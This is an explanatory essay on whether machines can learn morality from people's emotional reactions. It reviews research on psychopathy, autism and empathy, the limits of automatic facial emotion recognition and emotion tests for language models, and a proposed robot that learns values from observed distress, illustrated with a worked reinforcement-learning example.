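Blair and colleagues attribute the difference to the emotions people expect each act to cause. Talking in class makes the teacher angry unless the teacher permits it. Hitting makes the victim sad or afraid, whatever the rules are. If they are right, a robot that reduced every reaction to a single number for valence would lose the important distinction between anger and sadness or fear. The woman who refused her tablet, for example, both raised her voice and cried. Her anger may mean that the robot has overstepped, and her tears may mean that something has hurt her.

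The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that the theory explains why people find some things bad, but not why they judge them wrong. Natural disasters cause great distress, but nobody thinks they act wrongly. Blair and colleagues reply that a harmful act is wrong, and not merely bad, when the agent intended the harm. To cover drunk drivers, they count an act's expected consequences among its goals. In support, they cite an experiment by Joshua Knobe about a company chairman who starts a profitable program and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the program harmed the environment, 85% of participants thought he had harmed it intentionally, but when the program helped, only 23% thought he had helped intentionally. Blair and colleagues suggest that the expected harm stands out because it conflicts with the pleasant prospect of profit. They admit that the interpretation of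 these results is controversial.

Blair and colleagues' reply is weaker on Nichols's other example, a child who is punished for her own good. Nichols thinks people have rules about when harm is acceptable. Blair and colleagues object that he hasn't specified these rules, and ask whether they would allow someone to hurt a child to improve her table manners. In their own account, the observer weighs the child's distress against her future well-being. But they don't explain how much future well-being it takes to outweigh a given amount of distress, which a robot's designer would need to know.

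### Do antisocial people miss fear and sadness?

If seeing others' distress restrains people and teaches them, those who often hurt others might be worse at recognising it. Most of the research is on psychopathy, a combination of little empathy or remorse with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually measure it with a checklist scored from 0 to 40. The clinical threshold is 30, and most people score 4 or 5.

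*Deficits in facial affect recognition among antisocial populations* (Marsh and Blair, 2007) combined 20 studies and found poorer recognition of fear and sadness in antisocial groups, with the largest effect for fear. According to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, however, it found no difference between antisocial people with and without psychopathy. *Fear and Loathing in Psychopaths* (Wilson, Juodis and Porter, 2011) combined 22 investigations with 1,387 participants and found larger deficits for some emotions when participants had to answer in words, so part of the problem may be naming emotions. *Not just fear and sadness* (Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, 2012) covered 26 studies with 1,376 participants and found deficits for several other emotions as well, and for voices as well as faces. A deficit this general is harder to explain by a mechanism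 that responds only to distress, although it could fit Blair's later theory, in which the amygdala, a brain structure, learns from both distress and happiness.

The most recent estimate is small. *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025) combined 13 studies of adults across six emotions and found that people with high levels of psychopathy scored, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than comparison groups at recognising emotions in faces (*g* = −0.24, 95% confidence interval −0.41 to −0.06). If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 40% of the high-psychopathy group would still do better than the average member of the comparison group. Eleven of the 13 studies used offenders or people in prisons and forensic hospitals, and eight reported nothing about other psychiatric conditions, which could account for some of the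 difference.

Studies differ on whether people with more psychopathic traits are worse at recognising facial expressions. Barwiński (2014) tested 78 male offenders and found that the group with the most psychopathic traits identified 50% of expressions correctly, against 71% for the group with the fewest. Glass and Newman (2006) compared 50 high-scoring prisoners with 61 low-scoring ones and found no difference. Mowle and colleagues (2019) found that people high in psychopathy spent less time looking at emotional faces but recognised the emotions as well as others did. *Difficulties in facial emotion recognition* mentions a university sample in which people with high psychopathic traits were better at recognising fear.

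A gap of this size can't explain much callousness by itself. How people respond to an emotion once they have recognised it may matter more, and Blair reports that psychopathic people show weaker bodily responses to sad and fearful faces. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people with high psychopathy scores judged threatening someone with injury no worse than doing something that neither frightened nor hurt anyone, but they condemned physical harm about as much as low scorers did. That fits poorly with the idea that distress teaches people that harm in general is wrong, unless the high scorers had learned about physical harm in some other way. Hubble and colleagues (2015) provide better support for Blair. They trained young offenders to recognise negative emotions such as fear and sadness, and found that their later offending was less severe.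 But the study covered young offenders in general, so the result may not extend to psychopathy.

### Does moral agency need empathy?

Many philosophers have concluded that morality depends on empathy, since psychopaths lack both. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, disputes this by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Psychologists have often described autistic people as lacking empathy too, yet many autistic people have deep moral concerns and a strong sense of duty. Kennett takes this to favour Immanuel Kant's account of moral agency over David Hume's. On her view, moral agents have to treat other people's interests as reasons, just as they treat their own, and empathy only helps them find out what those interests are.

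Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, reports how Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith turned the comparison into a paradox. On their account, autistic people lack empathy but have a sense of morality, which should be impossible if empathy is the only source of morality. Kennett and Victoria McGeer both reject the claim that empathy is the source, though McGeer suggests that other feelings, such as a strong desire for order, support moral agency in autistic people. Michael Slote defends the claim by arguing that some autistic people may have empathy after all, as their attachment to animals suggests, and that Kennett's examples of moral behaviour may show only a desire to fit in or please. This last suggestion is hard to accept, since many people without autism also want to please others, and we don't usually conclude that they have no morality.

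A better answer to the paradox is that it uses "empathy" in two senses: recognizing what others feel (cognitive empathy) and responding emotionally to it (affective empathy). Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, argues that autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy, while their affective empathy is largely intact. Psychopaths have the opposite pattern. In a study by Marian Sigman and colleagues, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who did reacted emotionally and offered comfort as often as other children. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed people photographs and asked what the person in each was feeling. Autistic participants gave fewer correct answers, but after hearing the right answer they reacted as strongly as everyone else. The children who noticed in the hammer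 study may have been those with milder difficulties, which makes its result less conclusive. Dziobek's study largely avoids this problem because the experimenters told participants what the person in each photograph felt.

Bollard concludes that affective empathy is crucial to autistic people's ability to act from the respect for reasons that Kennett describes. Others go further and consider it necessary for moral agency, as a baseline on which reasoning can build. Driver, however, thinks that an agent must care about doing the right thing but needn't catch other people's feelings. For example, a doctor deciding whom to treat first after a disaster has to suppress such feelings, or despair would overwhelm him. Driver also argues that agents must be able to examine their own reactions and reject the biased ones.

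The comparison may also be unfair to autistic people. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) questions philosophers' routine claim that they lack moral empathy, and argues that non-autistic people have a limited ability to empathise with autistic people. A nurse who has never met an autistic patient may misread his flat voice as indifference, and a machine that learned from her judgements would make the same mistake.

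The argument from psychopathy also requires that psychopaths reason normally. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, reports wide agreement that they can't competently recognise or respond to moral reasons, but theorists disagree about why. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that their practical reasoning is impaired. If so, those who base morality on reason can explain psychopaths' conduct as well as those who base it on feeling. Blair (2005), in *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy*, compares his own theory with three others, which attribute psychopathy to frontal lobe damage, difficulty shifting attention away from a current goal, and a weak fear of punishment respectively. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* favours explaining psychopathy by several separate emotional problems rather than a single deficit.

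Each of these explanations suggests a different fault in a machine, so an engineer can learn from all of them without choosing between them. A care robot might ignore tears because its software can't recognise them, because its camera is pointing at the pill dispenser, because it gives them no weight, or because it can't work out what would help. The first fault resembles the difficulty that Bollard attributes to autistic people, and a better sensor or a habit of asking would fix it. No sensor would help a robot that gives distress no weight. That fault is the closest parallel to psychopathy, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has compared robots that follow moral rules without emotions to psychopaths. But a robot can give distress weight without feeling anything, and studies of humans can't settle whether that would be enough, since all their subjects have feelings of some kind.

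### Harm without tears, and tears without wrong

People's reactions don't always show whether somebody has wronged them, however well a machine reads those reactions. Driver discusses Slote's example of a man who doesn't know he has terminal cancer. He isn't sad, but a friend who knows will be sad for him, because the friend responds to his situation rather than his expression. The woman with the care robot could be just as cheerful while a pharmacist's error slowly damaged her kidneys, or while the robot's manufacturer sold recordings of her bedroom.

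Other victims are somewhere the robot can't see them. If it calls the nurse every time the woman cries, a man across town may have to wait for help on his kitchen floor. People who don't exist yet can't react at all. For example, careless use of antibiotics now upsets no one in the room, but it will make some infections harder to treat in thirty years.

Victims may also have stopped reacting. Suppose the woman's daughter took over her pension and all her decisions years ago. The woman protested at first, but nobody listened, and now she watches calmly as her daughter signs the forms. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have lowered them to fit what they can get. If a robot treated the woman's calm as consent, it would side with whoever had worn her down.

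Many upsetting acts are justified. A doctor who tells a patient that he can no longer drive may make him furious, and a robot is right to refuse a woman a second sleeping pill however much she pleads. Some distress comes from the sufferer's own prejudice. If the woman is frightened because her new nurse is black, her fear is real and the robot should speak to her kindly, but it has no reason to ask for a different nurse. And if she cries on her husband's anniversary, nobody has done anything wrong.

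Blair's theory can explain some of these cases. Someone who has learned from many victims that theft causes distress will recoil from stealing even when the owner would never find out. But this learning depends on somebody having reacted to a similar harm before, and it may not extend to kinds of harm that victims never discover.

### Graff's case for restricted domains

Nobody could complete a list of such exceptions, which supports Graff's view that moral sensitivity is a skill nobody can codify. He concludes that machines may be fit only for restricted domains of public morality. For instance, a program might allocate a hospital's appointments by published criteria that apply to everyone, but sitting with a crying woman and working out what is wrong is a different sort of task.

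Graff's argument is persuasive for machines that follow written rules. A designer might begin with "stop if the patient cries", then add "unless the drug is essential", then "unless she is crying about something else". Each exception handles one difficult case but not the next. But people can recognise a friend by her walk without being able to state a rule for it, and neural networks acquire comparable abilities from examples. So a machine might be able to learn moral sensitivity even though we can't write it down. The situational-judgement results that Brophy cites are limited evidence that machines can learn at least part of it.

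Adam Smith thought that we judge conduct well by imagining how an impartial spectator would feel about it, and he gave no fixed rules for doing so. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, sees a possible advantage for models that learn from examples, since they could train on a far wider range of circumstances than any of us meets in a lifetime. But Tomczak warns that a model would absorb the biases of the society that produced its examples, and might strengthen them by repeating them back to us. Learned systems can also fail when circumstances change. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, models trained on ordinary shopping couldn't predict what customers would suddenly want.

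Even if Graff is wrong about what machines could learn, restricting them may still be wise, because it is hard to check what a network has learned. A network that seems to recognize frightened patients might recognize only those who cry in good light. The choice of training examples matters even more if the builders use people's reactions to label the examples as good or bad. The undiscovered overdose and the daughter's control of the pension would both be labeled good, because each evening ended calmly. To correct those labels, the builders would need someone who knew what the woman's face didn't show, such as a pharmacist who had checked the dose.

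## How a machine reads emotional reactions, and how often it is wrong

Engineers who want software to recognise frightened patients must decide which signals to record and how to label the emotions behind them. They then train a model on examples labelled by people, often with information about the situation. Each choice relies on an assumption about how people show feelings, and some of these assumptions are doubtful. A machine's moral learning may depend on how well it detects emotions. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) proposes a robot that learns right and wrong partly from other people's reactions. Such a robot would learn little if it couldn't detect a cry of pain or a hurt expression.

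### Choosing the signals

Many researchers describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression down into small movements called action units. Unit 4 is a lowered brow, and unit 12 is the pull at the corners of the mouth in a smile. These units describe movements and do not identify feelings. Human coders need weeks of training to use the system, so engineers have written programs to do the coding. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, report that these programs agree with expert coders more than 90% of the time if the faces are posed, well lit, unobstructed and seen from the front. When 38 programs coded everyday images in a 2017 contest, accuracy fell below 83%. Scores on a stricter measure, which penalises both missed movements and false detections, were below 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A care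 robot may see its patient from the side, by lamplight, with a hand over her mouth, so it can misread her facial movements before it tries to infer her mood.

A microphone still works when someone turns away, but it also picks up other sounds, such as a television. Posture and gesture can also help a machine read emotion. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, argue that people express emotion with the whole body and that the face is never still, so a fixed facial expression leaves a lot out. *An Analysis of Body Language of Patients Using Artificial Intelligence* lists nodding, head position, hand gestures and eye movements among the signs that convey emotion. But posture can also have a physical cause, and a stooped back may be due to arthritis rather than grief.

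Other sensors measure changes that people can't easily control. Pupils widen when someone is excited, but also when the lights dim. Skin conductance, which increases with sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same when a person is angry, and it also rises with other emotions. According to Barrett and colleagues, hundreds of experiments have not revealed a pattern of bodily changes that reliably identifies any one emotion.

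The clinic's language model may have only text. It can learn things from text that no face shows, such as that yesterday's tablet made the patient faint, but relying on text assumes that people write what they feel, which the woman who was "a little dizzy" didn't do. Every signal also varies for reasons unrelated to emotion, so a builder has to consider what else could affect it where the machine will work.

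### Labels and training

Some datasets label examples with named emotions, such as anger or happiness. Others use scales for valence (how negative or positive the feeling is), arousal (how calm or worked up the person is) and sometimes dominance (how much in control the person feels). *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) describes both kinds, including CMU-MOSEI, which has more than 23,000 video segments of over 1,000 YouTube speakers. Each segment has a rating from highly negative to highly positive, and intensities for six emotions.

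A machine can easily act on a named emotion, but a short list of names assumes that feelings come in a few distinct kinds. Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Passions*, argue for a much richer account of emotion than the "basic six" of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Scales don't need such a list, but valence and arousal alone can't separate fear from anger, because both are unpleasant and agitated. Adding a scale for dominance helps, since angry people tend to feel more in control than frightened ones.

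*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes appraisal theories, which trace the parts of an expression to the person's judgements about an event, for example that it is sudden or that it stops her getting what she wants. Observers infer these judgements first and the emotion afterwards. Most research, according to the paper, instead assumes that each emotion has a standard face that a still photograph can capture and an observer can match to a template. A robot that could infer a person's judgements about an event could better choose what to ask her, because "something is in her way" is more informative than "angry".

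Raters usually assign these labels by judging what the person in a clip seems to feel, so the model learns to predict the raters' opinions. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues advise readers of such studies to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement". Raters' standards also shift. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sorted faces into "calm" and "upset", and those who saw more scowling faces needed a stronger scowl before they called a face upset. Someone who has spent a week labelling furious callers might therefore mark mild annoyance as calm. Builders could ask the people in the clips what they felt, but some people can't put their emotions into words.

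During training, the model predicts a label for each clip, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to bring its predictions closer to the raters' labels. The builders then test it on clips it wasn't trained on. A good score means that the model can predict how similar raters would label similar people. But speakers on YouTube know they have an audience, so their expressions may be a poor guide to those of an elderly woman alone in her kitchen. Poses by actors and volunteers may be an even worse guide. When Barrett and colleagues compared studies of posed and spontaneous faces, they found that people posing an emotion come closer to the textbook expression than people feeling it.

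### Do faces show what people feel?

Even a perfect record of facial movements might not reveal a person's feelings. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that people scowl when angry, frown when sad, and make a characteristic face for each of the other basic emotions. A machine can rely on this only if the expected face appears often when someone has the emotion (reliability) and rarely when they don't (specificity). The pattern also has to hold across different groups of people.

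Reliability is low. The largest meta-analysis in the review covers 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the figures for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The correlation between the intensity of the face and a measure of the emotion ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. Its average was 0.31, which means that differences in the face account for only about a tenth of the differences in the emotion. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, so a program that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss about three-quarters of cases.

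Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without having the emotion. Even when they aren't happy, people can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many take as a sign of real happiness. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters produced one, and in another, 25 of 119 did. All eight in the first study were interacting with somebody when they smiled, and having an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighters said they were.

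A defender of the common view could object to how these studies identify emotions. Researchers often assume that a film clip or a snake has caused fear, or they rely on what participants report. If some participants felt little or nothing, their blank faces count unfairly against the common view. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that every measure of emotion depends on human judgement, so the true figure could be higher than 22%.

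But weak emotions in the laboratory can't be the whole explanation. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors who had received detailed scenarios and were trying to convey the emotion clearly. Their expressions of each emotion still varied widely. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise were expressed with even moderate reliability and specificity.

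Barrett and colleagues conclude that facial movements have meaning, but that this meaning depends heavily on the person and the situation. In their view, commercial systems detect facial movements, not emotions. A rough sign that the woman is displeased may still justify asking her a question, but not noting in her medical records that she was angry.

### Adding context and combining signals

People rarely have to judge emotion from a face alone, and machines don't have to either. The usual reply to Barrett is that richer measurements recover information that six standard facial expressions leave out. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) supports this with 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. They determined which movements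 made up each dimension using software that scored 36 kinds of movement, including gestures such as putting a hand over the face.

The result shows that faces carry more information about feelings than the common view can capture. It doesn't show how often a machine would be right about one person on one occasion. A pattern can be clear across 45,000 videos and still be too weak for a nurse to use in judging whether a particular patient is afraid.

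Other signals can correct the impression a misleading face gives. In experiments that the psychologist Pamela Cole designed, a stranger gave preschool children a beautifully wrapped present that turned out to be disappointing, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. The children smiled and said thank you, so a program that analyzed only their mouths would have classified them as happy. However, they often kept their eyes down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the present.

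People use context to read faces too. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, observers' judgements of the emotion changed when they saw the scenario along with the photograph. This doesn't show that context makes people more accurate about what somebody really feels.

Barrett and colleagues agree with much of this reply. They recommend combining many individually weak signs, separately for each person and across many situations. A care robot is well placed to do this because it sees the same woman every day. It could learn that she frowns over crosswords and goes quiet when she is frightened. The clinic's model has no such history when it gets a single message from a patient it has never dealt with. But the robot would have to record her almost continuously in her own home, within any legal limits, and she would lose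 some privacy.

### Tests for language models

Large language models do well on abstract questions about emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) had six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, take five written tests ten times each. The models averaged 81%, while people in the tests' original validation studies averaged 56%.

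| Test | Task | Human sample | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Say what a character most likely feels, or what caused the feeling | 200 Australian students | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Identify two emotions in a longer story | 180 online workers | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action for a character | 112 Australian students | 78% | 52% |
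| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Choose helpful ways to think about one's own setback | 149 students and university staff | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Choose how to deal with another person's emotion | 149 students and university staff | 75% | 45% |

In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker is asked how Alfonso most likely feels. The right answer is relief. Experts or psychological theories determine the right answers, so a high score means that a model's answers match theirs. The questions for three of the tests are online, and the models may have been trained on them. But that can't easily explain the whole result, because the models did best on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright. Schlegel and colleagues also note that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland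 and may suit other cultures poorly.

The researchers left out the part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test that covers recognising emotions from nonverbal cues. For anyone who wants a machine to read people, this is the most important limitation.

Models that can process video do much worse at recognising emotions in clips. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 6,500 short clips from public datasets. The prompt listed the possible labels, and the tasks included recognising emotions under noise and identifying several emotions at once. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3% on recognition, and the average was 29.4%. These scores are hard to reconcile with a 2018 claim, which Schlegel and colleagues repeat, that automatic emotion recognition is now as accurate as humans are. But we can't tell how bad 39.3% is without knowing how people score on the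 same clips. Companies have since replaced many of the models in both studies, and newer ones may well do better.

Combining signals didn't guarantee a good score either. The seven models that used sound, pictures and text averaged about 25%, while two that used only sound and text scored 34% and 38%. The models differ in size and training, so this doesn't prove that pictures lowered the scores, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a system with more sensors reads people better.

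Zhang and colleagues also scored each step of the models' reasoning. GPT-4o recognised the emotion only 27.8% of the time, although 79.8% of its reasoning steps counted as correct. GPT-4o was also the judge and may have scored its own answers too highly, but five human experts who checked a sample of the scores mostly agreed with them. A model can evidently describe a trembling voice and lowered eyes quite accurately and still name the wrong emotion. This is a problem for Brophy's "sound confabulation", because a doctor who reads a sensible explanation may trust the label that comes with it.

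The gap between the two sets of results is less surprising because the written tests, like the ones Brophy cites, supply the relevant facts. A real Alfonso might hide his relief from his colleagues, or feel none because he expects to inherit the supervisor's work, and no theory can determine in advance which it will be. A better test of how well a machine reads people would compare its judgements with what those people later say they felt, and with the judgements of someone who knows them well.

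### Whose reactions does the machine misread?

A model that learns from one group's judgements can misread people who express or interpret emotions differently. People in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, for example, see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Americans associate with fear. Early studies of remote societies, which seemed to show that everybody recognises the same expressions, often made participants choose from a short list of emotions or photographs, and this inflates agreement. When people can choose other answers, they may call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled".

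Researchers using freer methods have found much more variation. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Of 27 Hadza participants who had little contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably matched the gasping face to a story about fear. The participants did better when choosing between a pleasant and an unpleasant expression, which suggests that people may recognize valence more consistently across cultures than named emotions.

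These studies tested human observers, so they don't measure how often a machine errs. But they show that a developer can't safely train a model on American raters' judgments and sell it everywhere. Checking the model locally may also be difficult. When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, they found no studies that measured the facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events.

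Skin tone may cause errors at an earlier stage. Software codes facial movements best when faces are well lit, so a camera that exposes dark skin poorly could lose the small shadows and creases the software depends on. An overall score can hide this problem. Suppose 90% of the faces in a test are light-skinned, and a detector reads 92% of them correctly but only 60% of the others. Its overall score would still be almost 89%. A clinic should therefore ask for the error rate for each group it serves, and for the number of people each rate is based on.

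A separate error rate for autistic people may not be enough. If non-autistic raters misread an autistic man, their mistake goes into both the training and test labels, so the model can get a perfect score while being wrong about him every time. The remedy is to use autistic people's own reports of what they felt as labels. The same applies to patients with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face so much that a delighted person looks bored. Such patients are common in elderly care, where builders hope to use these machines.

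### How much is an alarm worth?

A detector that works equally well for everyone can still give mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. In an invented example, a chat service handles 100,000 conversations, 500 of which involve serious distress. Its detector catches 90% of those 500 (450 conversations) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (4,975), so about 92% of its flags are false alarms.

| | Serious distress | No serious distress | Total |
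|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

About 8% of the alarms (450 of 5,425) are correct. The detector flags 90% of distressed people, but false alarms outnumber true ones because its 5% false-alarm rate applies to the much larger group of people who are not distressed.

An alarm still raises the probability of serious distress from 0.5% to about 8%, which is more than enough reason to ask how someone is. If the service asks everyone it flags, 4,975 people get a question they didn't need, and most of them won't mind. Sending the police instead would bring officers to those people's doors for no reason, and some of them would never confide in the service again. The service should therefore respond to alarms only in ways that are acceptable even though about eleven out of twelve are false.

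Asking also provides a second piece of evidence. Suppose 80% of the distressed people and 4% of the others give a worrying answer. That leaves 360 true alarms and 199 false ones, so about 64% of the remaining alarms are right, and a trained person could realistically look at all 559. But 90 people in serious distress have now told the service that they are fine, and the detector had already missed another 50. A reassuring answer shouldn't rule out distress if the person's earlier messages were alarming, and someone whose conversation raised no alarm may still be in distress.

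The same detector's alarms would be right far more often on a crisis line. If 20,000 of 100,000 callers were in serious distress, it would flag 18,000 of them and 4,000 other callers, so about 82% of its alarms would be right. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure to a clinic where most of the alarms would be false. To estimate how likely an alarm is to be right, the clinic needs to know roughly what share of its own patients are in serious distress. At the chat service's rate of distress, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% for half of the alarms to be right.

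## From a detected reaction to a choice of action

A care robot that detects that a patient may be upset still needs a way to choose its response. Designers can provide one in two basic ways, which Wallach described to Yale Scientific. In a top-down design, they choose moral rules or principles and program the machine to apply them. For example, a rule might make the robot wait fifteen minutes after a refusal. In a bottom-up design, they let the machine learn what to do from experience or examples. A robot might learn to stop interrupting the evening news because its patient keeps scowling. A hybrid design combines the two.

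Balkenius and colleagues propose a bottom-up design in which a robot learns largely from other people's emotional reactions. They describe the design's parts in some detail but didn't build or test the robot.

### Watching one agent hit another

In Balkenius and colleagues' standard scene, Agent 1 hits Agent 2, who cries out or looks hurt, while a robot watches. The robot should register the harm, attribute it to Agent 1, and enter an emotional state such as anger or compassion. This state should make it reproach Agent 1 and perhaps block the next blow. They think a robot needs seven competences to do this. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to the scene.

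| Competence | What it involves | Use in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological grounding | Internal variables and simulated hormones that make some states good or bad for the robot itself | Gives the robot a basis for treating damage as bad |
| Development | Acquiring values and emotional habits through a long history with people, as children do | Affects how strongly the robot reacts to a blow |
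| Social emotions | Reading others' reactions, and having states such as shame that depend on other people | Turns the cry of pain into a negative value |
| Observational learning | Learning from what happens between others | Lowers the value of hitting before the robot has hit anyone |
| Causal perception | Detecting what caused an event and who acted on whom | Connects the cry to Agent 1's blow |
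| Learning consequences | Remembering which actions led to which outcomes | Finds an action that might stop the hitting |
| Understanding goals | Inferring what others are trying to do | Distinguishes helping from hindering |

Balkenius and colleagues prefer this to programming a robot with rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. To follow such a law, a robot would have to understand it fully, reason perfectly about its consequences and perceive every situation accurately. They argue that a robot that learned about harm from its own observations could at least recognise the same situations again. This is too optimistic, since a robot that has learned from punches may not recognise that a shove on the stairs is harmful.

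In the simplest version of observational learning, Agent 2's cry lowers the value the robot assigns to hitting, just as if the robot had struck the blow. For this to work, seeing a blow must activate the same motor codes in the robot as delivering one. The robot can also lower the value it assigns to hitting by any agent.

The robot may also assign values to the people involved, which is riskier. Once it has learned that Agent 1 tends to hit Agent 2, it can step in sooner, and judging someone's character takes less computation than evaluating every situation anew. But a nurse who gives injections makes her patients wince at nearly every visit, so the robot could come to classify her as a bad agent. Balkenius and colleagues say that the victim's value could go down, because Agent 2 is someone who gets hit, or up, to compensate for the blow. They report that both happen in different situations,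 but a designer would have to make sure that the robot didn't learn to avoid victims.

Observation can also teach the wrong behaviour. In an experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children aged between three and a half and six watched an adult attack a doll, and were then more likely to attack it themselves. The doll couldn't cry or show any other reaction that could have taught them the attack was bad.

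### Hope, fear, relief and frustration

To turn reactions into values, Balkenius and colleagues use a simplified model of emotion adapted from the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls. It has four components, each with a value of zero or more. Hope is the expectation of something good, and fear is the expectation of something bad. Relief occurs when a feared event doesn't happen, and frustration when a hoped-for event doesn't happen. An emotional state is a list of four numbers:

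*E = ⟨e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄⟩*

The robot calculates its overall valence by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results:

*V(E) = v · E*, where *v = ⟨1, −1, 1, −1⟩*

Valence is hope minus fear plus relief minus frustration. For example, a robot with hope at 0.3, fear at 0.5, relief at 0 and frustration at 0.1 has a valence of −0.3.

The published article lists the last two components in the opposite order, with the omission of a good event (frustration) before the omission of a bad one (relief). In that order, its weights would make frustration pleasant and relief unpleasant. But the article also states that hope and relief are positive while fear and frustration are negative, so the order used here must be the intended one.

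A second set of weights gives the robot's arousal, which can determine how much attention it pays to something. Shame and pride fit into the same scheme, with shame as the expectation of scorn or punishment from others and pride as the expectation of praise. (Whether a robot with such states would really feel ashamed is a separate question.)

The robot's emotional state after an event depends on what it expected:

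*V(Eₜ₊₁) = V(Eₜ) − V(E′ₜ)*

Here *Eₜ* is the actual outcome, *E′ₜ* is the expected emotional state and *Eₜ₊₁* is the state that follows. If the robot expected a reaction of 0.5 and got 0.1, the new value is −0.4, so a mildly pleasant outcome leaves it disappointed. If it expected −0.8 and got −0.2, the new value is 0.6, which is relief.

The rule determines only the overall valence. A value of −0.4 could be fear, frustration or a mixture, and the robot might need to respond differently to each. Balkenius and colleagues see this ambiguity as an advantage because it allows for individual differences. The rule also doesn't fit one of their own examples. They say that someone who gets more praise than expected may become embarrassed, which they class as a negative emotion, but subtracting the expected value from the larger actual value gives a positive number.

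If the robot expects a patient's distress to have a value of −0.6 and it does, the rule gives a new value of zero. This result is odd, since we would worry about a nurse who stopped reacting to a patient because he cried every night. The robot can still avoid making the patient cry as long as it keeps a separate record of how bad the outcome was.

### Three bad evenings

Reinforcement learning can provide this record. A machine that uses it tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to prefer the actions that have earned more. Balkenius and colleagues suggest Q-learning, a common algorithm that stores a value *Q(s, a)* for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it updates the value as follows:

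*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]*

The reward is *r*, and *s′* is the machine's situation after the action. The term *max Q(s′, a′)* is the stored value of the best action available in *s′*, and the discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The square brackets therefore contain the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the stored one. The learning rate *α* is the fraction of this difference that the machine adds to the stored value, so it learns nothing if *α* = 0 and keeps only the new estimate if *α* = 1.

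Suppose the care robot assigns a value of 0.4 to insisting on the evening tablet and 0 to asking what is wrong, so it insists. The woman cries, and the robot's software gives her reaction a value of −0.6, which the robot uses as the reward. The learning rate is 0.2, and the robot's estimate of later rewards is zero, so the term with *γ* is zero. The same thing happens on the next two evenings.

| Evening | Value before | Reaction minus value | Change (× 0.2) | Value after |
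|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.64 | −0.128 | −0.088 |

After the third evening, insisting has a lower value than asking, so the robot will usually ask. If it kept insisting and she kept crying, the value of insisting would change less each time and approach −0.6.

Asking is probably what a good nurse would have done on the first evening. But the robot hasn't learned why insisting went badly, so its lesson may be wrong. If the tablet had made the woman faint, the tablet is the problem, and the robot would keep offering it, only more politely. If all three evenings fell in the week of her husband's anniversary, insisting might cause no trouble in an ordinary week, but the algorithm as described here treats every evening the same. The robot may also be slow to discover its mistake, because it now rarely insists and so gets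 few chances to see her react calmly. The value can stay near −0.088 for months.

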